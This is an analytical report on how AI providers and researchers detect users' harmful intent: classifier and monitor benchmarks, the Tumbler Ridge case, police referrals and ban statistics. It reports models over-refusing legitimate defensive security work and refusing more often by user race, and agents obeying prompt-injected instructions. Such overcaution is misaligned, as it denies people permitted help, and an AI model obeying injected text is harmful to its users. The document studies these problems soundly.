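How strong a warning three referrals were depends on how many other children had three referrals and a fascination with violence but never harmed anyone, however damning the referrals look in hindsight. Neither an inquiry into one attacker nor a study of 170 attackers can provide that number, because both cover only people who attacked.

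Cases like this one make people report more. Referrals between the attack and March 2025 were 34% higher than in the same period a year earlier, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*, though the Home Office cautioned against attributing the trend directly to Southport. Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reports 286 referrals for fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks from April to June 2025, and 183 from July to September, when schools were on holiday. Children were presumably no less dangerous in the summer, so the number of referrals seems to depend heavily on how many adults are watching and how worried they are.

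Officials can also lower the threshold for sending a referral to a Channel panel, but how much work this adds depends heavily on the rule they choose. In the year to March 2025, 4,917 referrals had no identified ideology, while panels discussed only 1,727 referrals in total. Sending every case without an ideology to a panel would nearly triple the panels' work, even if they discussed nothing else. Sending only repeat referrals would add far less work. The 10,293 referrals in the later year concerned 9,957 people, so at most 336 were repeats within the year, though some people will have had earlier referrals in other years. The government has issued guidance along these lines, according to a written statement to the UK Parliament.

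If assessors get more referrals but no more time, they may also overlook a dangerous case they would once have caught. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) acknowledges that the growth in cases has put pressure on the system.

When officials miss an attacker, a public inquiry follows, but few people hear about it when they question a child for no good reason. Officials therefore have strong reasons to lower the threshold after an attack and weak ones to raise it again. AI companies face the same pressure after cases such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting but had not told the police.

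### Leakage to a chatbot

A friend who hears a threat may misremember it or not report it. If the person making the threat types it to a chatbot, the provider has the exact words, the date and everything else he wrote to the chatbot that month. The provider may also have evidence of preparation. For example, a user might complain about his former boss in March, ask about her working hours in April and ask in May how to get a rifle into the building. Those messages would be a record of the pathway behaviour assessed with TRAP-18.

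Attackers' own writing can contain a lot of such evidence. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues describe a study of manifestos by 30 lone actors who had planned or committed attacks, in which researchers could score 17 of the 18 items in TRAP-18. But people write manifestos to explain themselves, usually after they have made up their minds. Other researchers who scored 77 cases from news reports and other public sources had to leave half the items blank on average. The evidence available to a provider falls somewhere between the two, since a user may confide a great deal or may only ask about rifles.

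Attackers may not leak their intentions to chatbots as often as they do to people. Of the 79 attackers in Peterson and colleagues' data who leaked, 52 did so in person and only 10 online, but many of those attacks predate social media and all predate ChatGPT. Some people leak to frighten a colleague or in the hope that a friend will stop them, and a chatbot may not serve either purpose. However, someone who would never tell a friend may write to a chatbot as he would in a diary.

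The comparison group is also different, and probably much larger. Novelists write murderers' thoughts in the first person. People who have just lost their jobs type things they do not mean, perhaps more freely because they think nobody will read them. People studying terrorism ask how past attackers prepared. All of them produce text that matches items on an assessor's list, but a provider that counted them would not know which of them later hurt someone. Warren and colleagues could find out only because they had access to police records.

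A provider also knows little about the user's life. A colleague who hears a man make a threat may know that he owns guns, that his wife has left him, or that he often makes such threats. A Channel panel can ask a person's teacher and doctor about him. A provider can have its model ask the user, who may lie, or it can pass the conversation to the police, who can make enquiries. But involving the police is itself a serious step.

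Among the mass shooters, leakage was associated with previous counselling and with having been suicidal, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that it is often a cry for help. A study of attackers alone cannot show that this is true of everyone who makes such remarks, but the 16 suicides in the Australian group are another reason to take the possibility seriously. Peterson and colleagues also warn that an inappropriate response will deter leakage. If users learn that a violent remark brings a ban or a visit from the police, the few who mean it may stop making such remarks along with those who are only venting, and the company would lose that warning.

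## Tests of classifiers that judge AI users' intent

A provider may hold months of a user's writing but cannot pay people to read everything its users write, so software has to do the first reading. Researchers published several tests of such software in 2026, some with sensitivities above 90%. How well those figures measure the detection of malicious intent depends on how the researchers decided which users were malicious. They may have relied on the fact that a writer was instructed to pose as a scammer, on an annotator's guess, or on a known outcome such as a conviction.

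### Reading one request

The simplest classifier labels a single request safe or harmful before the model answers. It is fast and takes little computation, but it can judge only the words of that request. Such classifiers are often misled by alarming words or harmless-sounding cover stories. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both faults by training a classifier to describe what the user wants before it labels the request.

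Researchers took prompts from an existing safety dataset and kept the hard cases, which another classifier had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Annotators read each prompt with no other context, wrote a sentence about the user's purpose and labelled the prompt. They produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

The best classifier was rewarded during training for correct labels and for descriptions of purpose that matched the annotators'. Its average F1 was 0.836 on five other benchmarks. The same training without the reward for descriptions gave 0.818, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 with no special training. Describing the purpose therefore seems to help a little.

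The "true intents" in the paper's title are the annotators' guesses, since nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they intended. When two annotators labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55, where 0 is chance. Their labels matched the original dataset's on 72% of prompts, so a classifier that perfectly reproduced one set of labels would be wrong on 28% of prompts when scored against the other. Annotators would presumably agree more on easier prompts, but judging intent correctly matters most on the hard ones.

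The more elaborate training methods also left about 30% of the simplest version's errors uncorrected, many of them on dual-use requests. Better training cannot do much to help a classifier judge intent from a request that a tester and a thief are equally likely to send.

### Reading a whole conversation

A language model can instead read a conversation as it unfolds and judge where it is heading. This matters when a user splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of such a monitor on about 6,200 conversations between a user and an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email).

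With a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the split-up jobs, while one that judged the message with everything before it as context caught 94%.

Monitors also tended to flag conversations too early. In only half of these conversations, the best monitor placed its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the job. An early flag may fall on a preparatory step that an innocent user would also take.

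Other conversations in the benchmark involved prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The agent followed the instruction in the harmful versions and ignored it in the harmless ones. A monitor that judged the conversation's overall purpose could hardly tell the two versions apart, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52. When the researchers had it judge the agent's actions instead, the area rose to 0.985.

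The user is innocent in both versions, so even a correct alarm is not evidence of hostile intent. A company that banned users over these alarms would be banning victims of the attack.

The researchers also created versions of the split-up jobs in which the agent refused the harmful request. They counted these as harmless because the agent never carried it out. Monitors focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them, depending on the underlying model, with a few models outside that range. For a company that wants to know what the user intended, many of these flags would be correct, because someone who asks an agent to steal passwords has the same aim whether or not the agent agrees.

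### Reading the model's activations

Having a second language model check every step of a long session is slow and expensive. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the first model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues describe a probe for a large model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe produces a new harm score at every token (a word or part of a word) and carries forward a summary of the earlier text, so it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing.

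The researchers set the probe to flag no more than 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. On 6,282 new conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of the conversations that contained none. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages when calibrated to the same limit.

A language model decided which passages were harmful by working through questions about the company's cybersecurity policy. If different plausible answers led to different verdicts, the researchers left the passage unlabelled and did not score it, so the 93.1% covers only passages on which the model's verdict was clear. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on about a million labels from the same model.

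The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary, benign coding sessions (0.56%) at the same threshold and 3 (0.09%) at a stricter one. Its false positive rate was about ten times higher on the main test set, where the harmless conversations were deliberately difficult. Three general-purpose language models each flagged between zero and three of the coding sessions at the looser threshold, though they judged whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously.

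A probe has more chances to be wrong in a long session, much as a screening test does when it is repeated. The longest coding session had about a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe flagged fewer sessions of more than 128,000 tokens than two alternative probes did, but the estimates were too imprecise to detect small differences. In a separate set of synthetic conversations, all the methods became worse at telling harmful passages from harmless ones as the preceding text grew longer.

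The probe had less of an advantage on isolated requests. It caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of 750 benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 14. Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer harmful requests (75.5%) but flagged only 2.9% of the benign ones, a ratio of about 26. The probe was also less accurate on data from deployed use than on the synthetic conversations, so synthetic results alone are not a reliable measure of its accuracy.

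### Adding up an account's history

All these designs can miss a user who spreads a job over several conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a running record for each account. Experts first list the components needed for a particular harm, such as a fake login page and a deceptive email for a password-stealing scheme. A language model then checks which components the assistant has produced in each conversation, and the system flags any account that has collected enough of them.

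The researchers tested the account-level record on 336 cases, using scripted attacks and real ChatGPT conversations. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. Precision was about 95% for both, but the researchers had balanced the test set, so precision would be far lower where attackers are rare.

Isak and Dressman track what users have obtained instead of what they say they want, because anyone can invent an innocent reason. That is sensible if the aim is to limit harm. But a flag then means that a user has collected the parts of an attack, and they may have had honest uses for all of them.

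The detector never removes anything from a customer's record, so long-standing customers could eventually be flagged for honest work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a web developer has a 5% chance each month of needing each of three components for honest work. The chance that he collects all three in his first month is 1 in 8,000, but within three years it is about 60%. The published test did not follow innocent accounts for years. It also covered only two kinds of harm and assumed that attackers kept to one account and did not adapt to the detector.

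### Two models with the same F1

Many of these researchers summarise their results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high, but it changes with the share of users who are malicious because precision does. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.90 if half the users are malicious, and 0.15 if 1% are. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for this reason and report sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate instead.

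F1 can also hide what happened earlier in a screening process. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gave ten language models 51 days of records from a simulated company and tested whether they could find employees who posed a threat to it. Each model screened the staff, then investigated anyone it had flagged and gave a final verdict.

| | DeepSeek v3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers identified in final verdicts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
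| Innocent people accused in final verdicts | 1 | 1 |
| F1 of final verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Innocent employees flagged in early screening | 1 of 48 | 39 of 48 |
| False positive rate in early screening | 0.021 | 0.813 |

Both models' final verdicts had a precision of two-thirds and a sensitivity of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. But Llama had earlier flagged 39 innocent employees, based on records from before the attackers did anything wrong, while DeepSeek had flagged one. A real firm would have investigated those 39 people without cause. The F1 of the final verdicts doesn't reflect this difference because Llama's own investigation later cleared nearly everyone it had wrongly flagged.

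Flynt also calculated F1 for the screening that preceded the verdicts. It was 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Llama, so F1 can reveal the problem if calculated at the right stage. F1 is also very coarse with only two scored attackers. Clearing one more innocent person would have raised either model's final F1 from 0.80 to 1.

The innocent person whom both models accused was the victim of a phone scam. An attacker had tricked him and then logged in to his account, and eight of the ten models treated the strange login as evidence against him. An AI company could make the same mistake if someone stole a customer's account and used it to plan a crime.

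### What "malicious" means in these tests

A message can deserve a moderator's attention even if its author means no harm. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for problems such as romance scams, bullying and attempts to recruit people to launder money. Language models wrote 2,332 test cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages, including Surzhyk, which combines Ukrainian and Russian.

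On the English cases, the service caught 88.6% of the harmful messages and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 68. This is a good result, because the harmless messages were often very similar to the harmful ones. But if one message in 100 were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories where the service flagged any harmless messages.

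The labels depended on the role the author had assigned to the speaker. Scammers' messages counted as harmful, as did victims' accounts of a scam in progress and bystanders' reports of one. Victims and bystanders supplied 365 of the 1,179 harmful cases, or 31%. Across all languages, the service flagged 95.1% of perpetrators' messages, 89.9% of victims' and 63.6% of bystanders'. These labels make sense for a service that alerts moderators, who may need to help the victim, but a provider trying to identify hostile users would want almost no messages from victims or bystanders to be flagged.

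The results may also overstate the service's performance. The service caught only 19 of 28 harmful messages written by a language model from a family that the researcher had otherwise left out of the test. When he repeated the whole test twice under the same version number, the service decided 3.2% of cases differently in at least one run. A contractor hired by the vendor paid for the study, and one person reviewed the labels with help from a language model.

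The next table compares what the labels in these tests rest on.

| Test | Material | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts from a safety dataset | Annotators' guesses from the prompt alone |
| Pramod and colleagues | Conversations completed by a language model | The script for each conversation |
| Alfano and colleagues | Automated attacks, purchased data and deployed use | A language model's reading of a written policy |
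| Isak and Dressman | Scripted attacks and real chats | A language model's check of what the attack produced |
| Flynt | Records of a simulated firm | Roles assigned by the simulation |
| Tuzhykov | Messages written by language models | Roles assigned to the speakers |

The researchers measured whether software could recognise harmful content or scripted behaviour. None of them established what a real user had planned, and no row in the table uses a known outcome, such as a fraud that a victim later confirmed. Their tests can still identify a bad classifier, since one that misses obvious scripted attacks will probably miss many real ones. A high score is less informative, because real attackers may behave differently from the scripts and innocent users may happen to match them.

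Some labels are doubtful even as judgements about content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, gives examples of benchmark prompts that its developers consider mislabelled, including "Tell me a joke about men", which the benchmark labels harmful. The developers have an interest in blaming the benchmark for their classifier's apparent errors, but it is hard to see hostile intent in that request.

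### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

People who defend computers use the same vocabulary as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences of this overlap using 2,390 conversations from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The setting is better evidence of intent than an annotator's guess, because the students were there to defend the systems.

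The models refused or gave evasive help in 12.2% of the conversations. The rate was 30.5% when a prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% otherwise. It was 43.8% for requests to make a system harder to attack and 34.3% for help with analysing malicious software. A student under attack who asked how to close a weakness could therefore be less likely to get a full answer than one who asked a routine question about a log file.

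These refusals came from three models released in 2024, not from a dedicated intent classifier, and newer models may do better. The study had no attackers among its users, so it cannot show what the refusals would have prevented. The 12.2% figure is in effect a false positive rate for people doing authorised work, which a provider would have to weigh against sensitivity to real attacks.

Ordinary users also make requests that can look malicious. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) notes that someone may ask a model to polish a scammer's email or to draft a reply that wastes a scammer's time. Both messages are deceptive, so a classifier that looks only for deception would also flag the person baiting the scammer.

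### Claims that anyone can type

In the competition data, the models were more likely to refuse legitimate users who said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when their requests were sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate on that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

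The highest rate, 50%, was for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary. That figure deserves little weight because the published rates imply only about ten such conversations.

The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate these claims with people trying to trick them. Treating a claim as suspicious would be reasonable if attackers made it more often than defenders, but data from defenders alone cannot show whether they do.

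The value of a claim as evidence also depends on whether attackers know that it works. Suppose that 60% of security testers say they are authorised and 30% of attackers falsely say the same. The claim then doubles the odds that a user is legitimate. If attackers learn that it helps and 60% of them start making it, the claim no longer changes the odds, even though testers still make it at the same rate.

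Conventional computer systems verify identity by checking a login or a cryptographic credential instead of believing what someone types. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a language model that accepted a user's false claim to be its developer but still refused to reveal passwords and other secrets. The refusal was the important safeguard, because a model can misidentify a user and do little damage if a typed claim never gives access to anything dangerous.

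A platform can also supply context that a user cannot easily fake, such as whether a message came from a dating app or a helpline. When Tuzhykov declared the setting of each conversation, the share of harmful helpline cases that the service detected fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. This fits the vendor's guidance that a declared setting can make the service respond less urgently. But the vendor released a new version between the two runs, so declaring the setting may not be the only cause.

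### Differences by group and language

A model may treat users differently because of things they say about themselves that have no bearing on intent. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia and varied one word in the user's description of himself. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. The other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did not refuse any users.

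Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so the model may often have misread the request rather than classified the user's intent as malicious. That would not explain why the misreadings varied with race. Haq and Saldías also argue that writing in dialect makes the model less likely to refuse, but their counts for African American English give this little support. When users did not describe themselves, Gemma evaded 116 requests in that dialect and 95 in standard English. It evaded 630 when users wrote in standard English and said they were Black. Leaving out the description seems to have mattered more than the dialect.

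Identity words can trigger a refusal even when the user requests nothing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B refusing to respond to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity". A classifier that learned to associate identity words with harm would flag innocent members of some groups more often, and its overall false positive rate would not reveal the disparity.

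Accuracy also varies by language, though not always in the expected direction. Tuteliq's service caught 92.6% of harmful messages in Ukrainian and 97.9% in Surzhyk, compared with 88.6% in English. It also wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English. But all seven wrongly flagged Ukrainian messages were originally harmful ones that a language model had edited to make harmless, and the model may have left some of the harm in. The Surzhyk results are imprecise because they come from only 95 cases.

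*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from similar harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, which widened the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which sells a competing kind of product, but the study used public test data.

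*AfriGuard* (2026) likewise reports better performance in English than in African languages, even for a classifier trained on both. The gap may be smaller for the safeguards built into chatbots. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that those safeguards were usually only slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

A company that checks only for false positives can miss such a gap. Suppose a classifier performs so poorly in Arabic that it flags almost nothing in that language. Users writing in Arabic would have the lowest false positive rate of any group, and the company might conclude that it treated them best. But the classifier would miss nearly every attacker writing in Arabic, and the people those attackers threatened would have the least protection.

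## What AI companies' bans and police referrals show

AI companies are better placed than researchers to learn whether a flag was right, because they act on real users and the police sometimes find out what those users were planning. So far the companies have published little beyond counts of the accounts they banned or reported. In the best-known case, OpenAI flagged a future killer but did not call the police.

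### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later explained that the activity had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", the company's threshold for a police referral.

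On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people: her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school (Michigan Public, 2026). She injured about 25 others and killed herself.

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police two days after the attack. After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. On 26 February its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria and that, under the new criteria, it would report the account it had banned in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, according to a TechCrunch story cited in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

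In September the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A journalist has since revealed some of the conversations.

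### Detection, referral and the ban

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged one worrying account out of hundreds of millions, and at least some of the people who read it saw what it might mean. Because detection had worked, a more accurate classifier would not have changed what followed.

Detection seems to have worked less well in other cases. Mother Jones (2026) describes the chats of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had asked when the student union would be busiest, and three minutes before the shooting he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. OpenAI said it identified his account after learning of the attack. A Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, some of them about stabbing tactics. OpenAI had not commented on his case by April 2026, so outsiders do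 not know whether it had flagged him.

The decision not to refer Van Rootselaar depended heavily on the word "imminent". She attacked eight months after the ban. If she had no date or definite plan in June, the managers may have applied their rule correctly, in which case the rule was at fault. A company that waits for signs of imminent violence will report few people who are months away from acting. It will also miss attackers who speak only vaguely about violence, as most who leak their intentions do.

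The ban did little to protect anyone, because she had another account. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and carry on. A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to watch, since the company can no longer monitor a user who moves to an unlinked account or to another company's chatbot.

The province's claim that a call to the police could have prevented the attack is plausible, though nobody can show that it would have. Officers had been to the family's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, and at one point they had confiscated guns there and later returned them. She had also been hospitalised involuntarily. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that she had apparently made a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting at a mall. Officers knew part of this history and had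 not prevented the attack, so one more report might have changed nothing. But the police had not seen the chats, and OpenAI presumably knew nothing about the guns or the hospital stay. Because the two sets of evidence came from different sources, they would have been a much stronger warning together than either was alone.

### How many accounts looked like hers?

In June, the managers had to judge how likely a user with such an account was to kill someone. That depends on how many other people had written similar things and never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published that number. The decision can look like an obvious mistake now because everyone knows who the user was.

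A person who knows OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of the total. That leaves their number unclear, because even one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time would have been 80,000 people. If the attacker's account was one of 50 similar ones and no other owner attacked, the chance that any one owner would attack was 2%. If it was one of 20,000, the chance was 0.005%.

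The true number was probably closer to the low end, since a company can hardly have a dozen employees debate thousands of accounts. OpenAI's later figures also allow a rough guess. The company says she would have met its revised criteria for referral, and it made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 800 a year at that rate. Suppose that one in 800 people who meet those criteria would otherwise commit a mass killing, and that the police would prevent half of the killings they were warned about. Referring everyone would then be worthwhile if preventing a massacre did about 1,600 times as much good as a needless referral did harm, which does not seem absurd when a massacre can take eight lives.

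The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. ChatGPT had fewer users in 2025, and OpenAI may have loosened its criteria again since February. Some of the other 799 people may have been planning a lesser crime that the police could also prevent, which would strengthen the case for referring them.

OpenAI could replace this guess with a measurement by applying the new criteria to every account it had previously banned over violence and counting how many it would now refer. O'Leary's letter gives the result for only one account, whose owner had already killed eight people. Any sufficiently loose rule would pass that test. If OpenAI had rechecked its old bans when it changed the criteria, someone might also have looked at this account again in time. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which was before the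 attack.

### Lower thresholds and more than 200 referrals

In August 2025 OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter relaxed this standard so that a user could be considered an imminent risk without having discussed a target, means or timing. By April 2026 OpenAI said that it does notify the police, rather than that it may, when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm, and it no longer included the words "serious physical". Dropping those words may be loose drafting, but a reviewer who took the new wording literally would report more people. The April statement also describes further investigation, using structured criteria, of the few cases that seem most serious.

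On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the reports, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals.

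OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

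If those dates are right, the police arrested him around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. The case may still be a success, but an arrest and a contested accusation do not establish what the farmer intended. Two chosen examples, like TSA's encouraging stories about SPOT, also cannot show how the other referrals turned out.

The number of referrals puts an upper limit on OpenAI's false positive rate. OpenAI made 200 referrals in the quarter and has 1.2 billion weekly users, so even if every referral were wrong, the rate would be about one in six million. That is far lower than any published test of a classifier has demonstrated. For nearly everything the software flags, human reviewers presumably either dismiss the flag or ban the user.

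The count also limits sensitivity. If one weekly user in a million were planning serious violence, as in the earlier hypothetical, there would be 1,200 such people, and 200 referrals could include at most a sixth of them. Precision, which matters most to someone facing a police visit, could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months. It says the report will assess how well its safeguards work, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing specific figures. A report based mainly on examples would have the same weakness as the two news stories.

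The October announcement also included measures milder than calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account if this happens several times. A novelist flagged once by mistake would therefore lose only that conversation. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

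Under one of the new limits, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". So OpenAI will not have to judge users' intent or work out which of them are historians or journalists, but those users will get less detail too.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Two of Anthropic's police referrals became public in the autumn of 2026, and Brinsa describes the first. On a Friday in August, a man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned him. He told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

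His claim that he was joking is poor evidence either way, because a real plotter would say the same. Four days was a long time for Anthropic to wait if the danger was imminent, unless its reviewers did not see the messages until after the weekend.

Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy, according to the Standard's reporting as relayed by Boguslaw in The American Prospect. This protects the user's privacy, but it leaves officers with only the company's description of what he wrote, so they cannot act as an independent second stage of review.

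In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude on a Saturday morning in September that she was going to shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, reports that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them and the company alerted the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she told them that she used Claude like a diary.

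Prosecutors charged her with making written threats, a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A conviction might establish only that she wrote a threat, which Anthropic already knew, so it would not necessarily confirm that the company was right. To learn whether she had a plan, an auditor would need to know what investigators found apart from the chat, such as visits to the sheriff's office or notes about its entrances.

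Anthropic's published policy lets it disclose a user's data without a legal order if it believes that an emergency could cause imminent physical harm or death and that disclosure may avert it. Brinsa objects that the company does not explain who makes this decision, how quickly, or at what threshold. Anthropic's transparency pages do not include the number of police referrals, so the count of two referrals is a minimum.

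The San Francisco case also involved a conflict of interest, because Anthropic was judging a threat against its own chief executive. According to Boguslaw, the company keeps a list of "persons of interest" and had already been tracking several of the people it reported to the police over various incidents. A firm has a right to protect its staff, but it may well be quicker to report a threat against its executives than one against a stranger's former wife. Only a count of referrals by type of target could show whether it is.

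### What millions of bans measure

Bans are much more common than police referrals. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. The table also uses archived editions of the hub from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), and appeal figures that the campaign group No AI Lockout copied from the hub. The last column is calculated from the others.

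| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the number of people who meant harm probably did not grow as fast. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve, and one person can open many accounts. The totals do not separate someone who wanted to poison people from someone in an unsupported country who wanted help with homework, so they cannot be used to count hostile users.

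Successful appeals rose nearly 25-fold, and the success rate more than tripled. The published figures don't show why. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, become more willing to admit mistakes, or banned a large group for a reason that was easy to disprove.

They also leave the number of wrongful bans in early 2026 very uncertain. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every other ban was right, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or about 0.4% of those it banned. If users who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be 1.2 million. The actual number is probably well below 1.2 million, since someone running a thousand spam accounts is unlikely to appeal for each of them. But some innocent users open an account elsewhere instead of appealing, and reviewers may reject appeals they should have accepted.

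A successful appeal does not prove that a user was harmless. In a lawsuit against OpenAI reported by Hoodline (2026), a woman identified as Doe alleges that the company deactivated a man's account in August 2025 and that human reviewers then restored it. In November she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse, copied to the police and the FBI. She says OpenAI acknowledged the notice but did not follow up or warn the people named in his chats. According to the complaint, police arrested him the following January for four alleged felonies, including an armed assault and a bomb threat.

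If the allegations are true, the reviewers were wrong to reverse the original flag. Their reversal would still appear in a table of appeals as a corrected false positive.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. It lists government requests for data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but these came from the authorities, so they are not referrals by OpenAI to the police. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that European law requires the company to report on its moderation and on users' complaints in the EU. Such figures can show how often users contested decisions, but not whether a person banned over violence was planning any.

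Companies can identify child abuse images much more easily than murder plots because they can compare uploaded files with known images. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from these matches. A match is strong evidence of what the file contains, but no company has a similar list of known murder plots to compare with a conversation.

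### How investigators find organised misuse

AI companies also publish reports about groups they caught using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. These reports contain more evidence about intent than the ban totals do, largely because the investigators look beyond the conversation.

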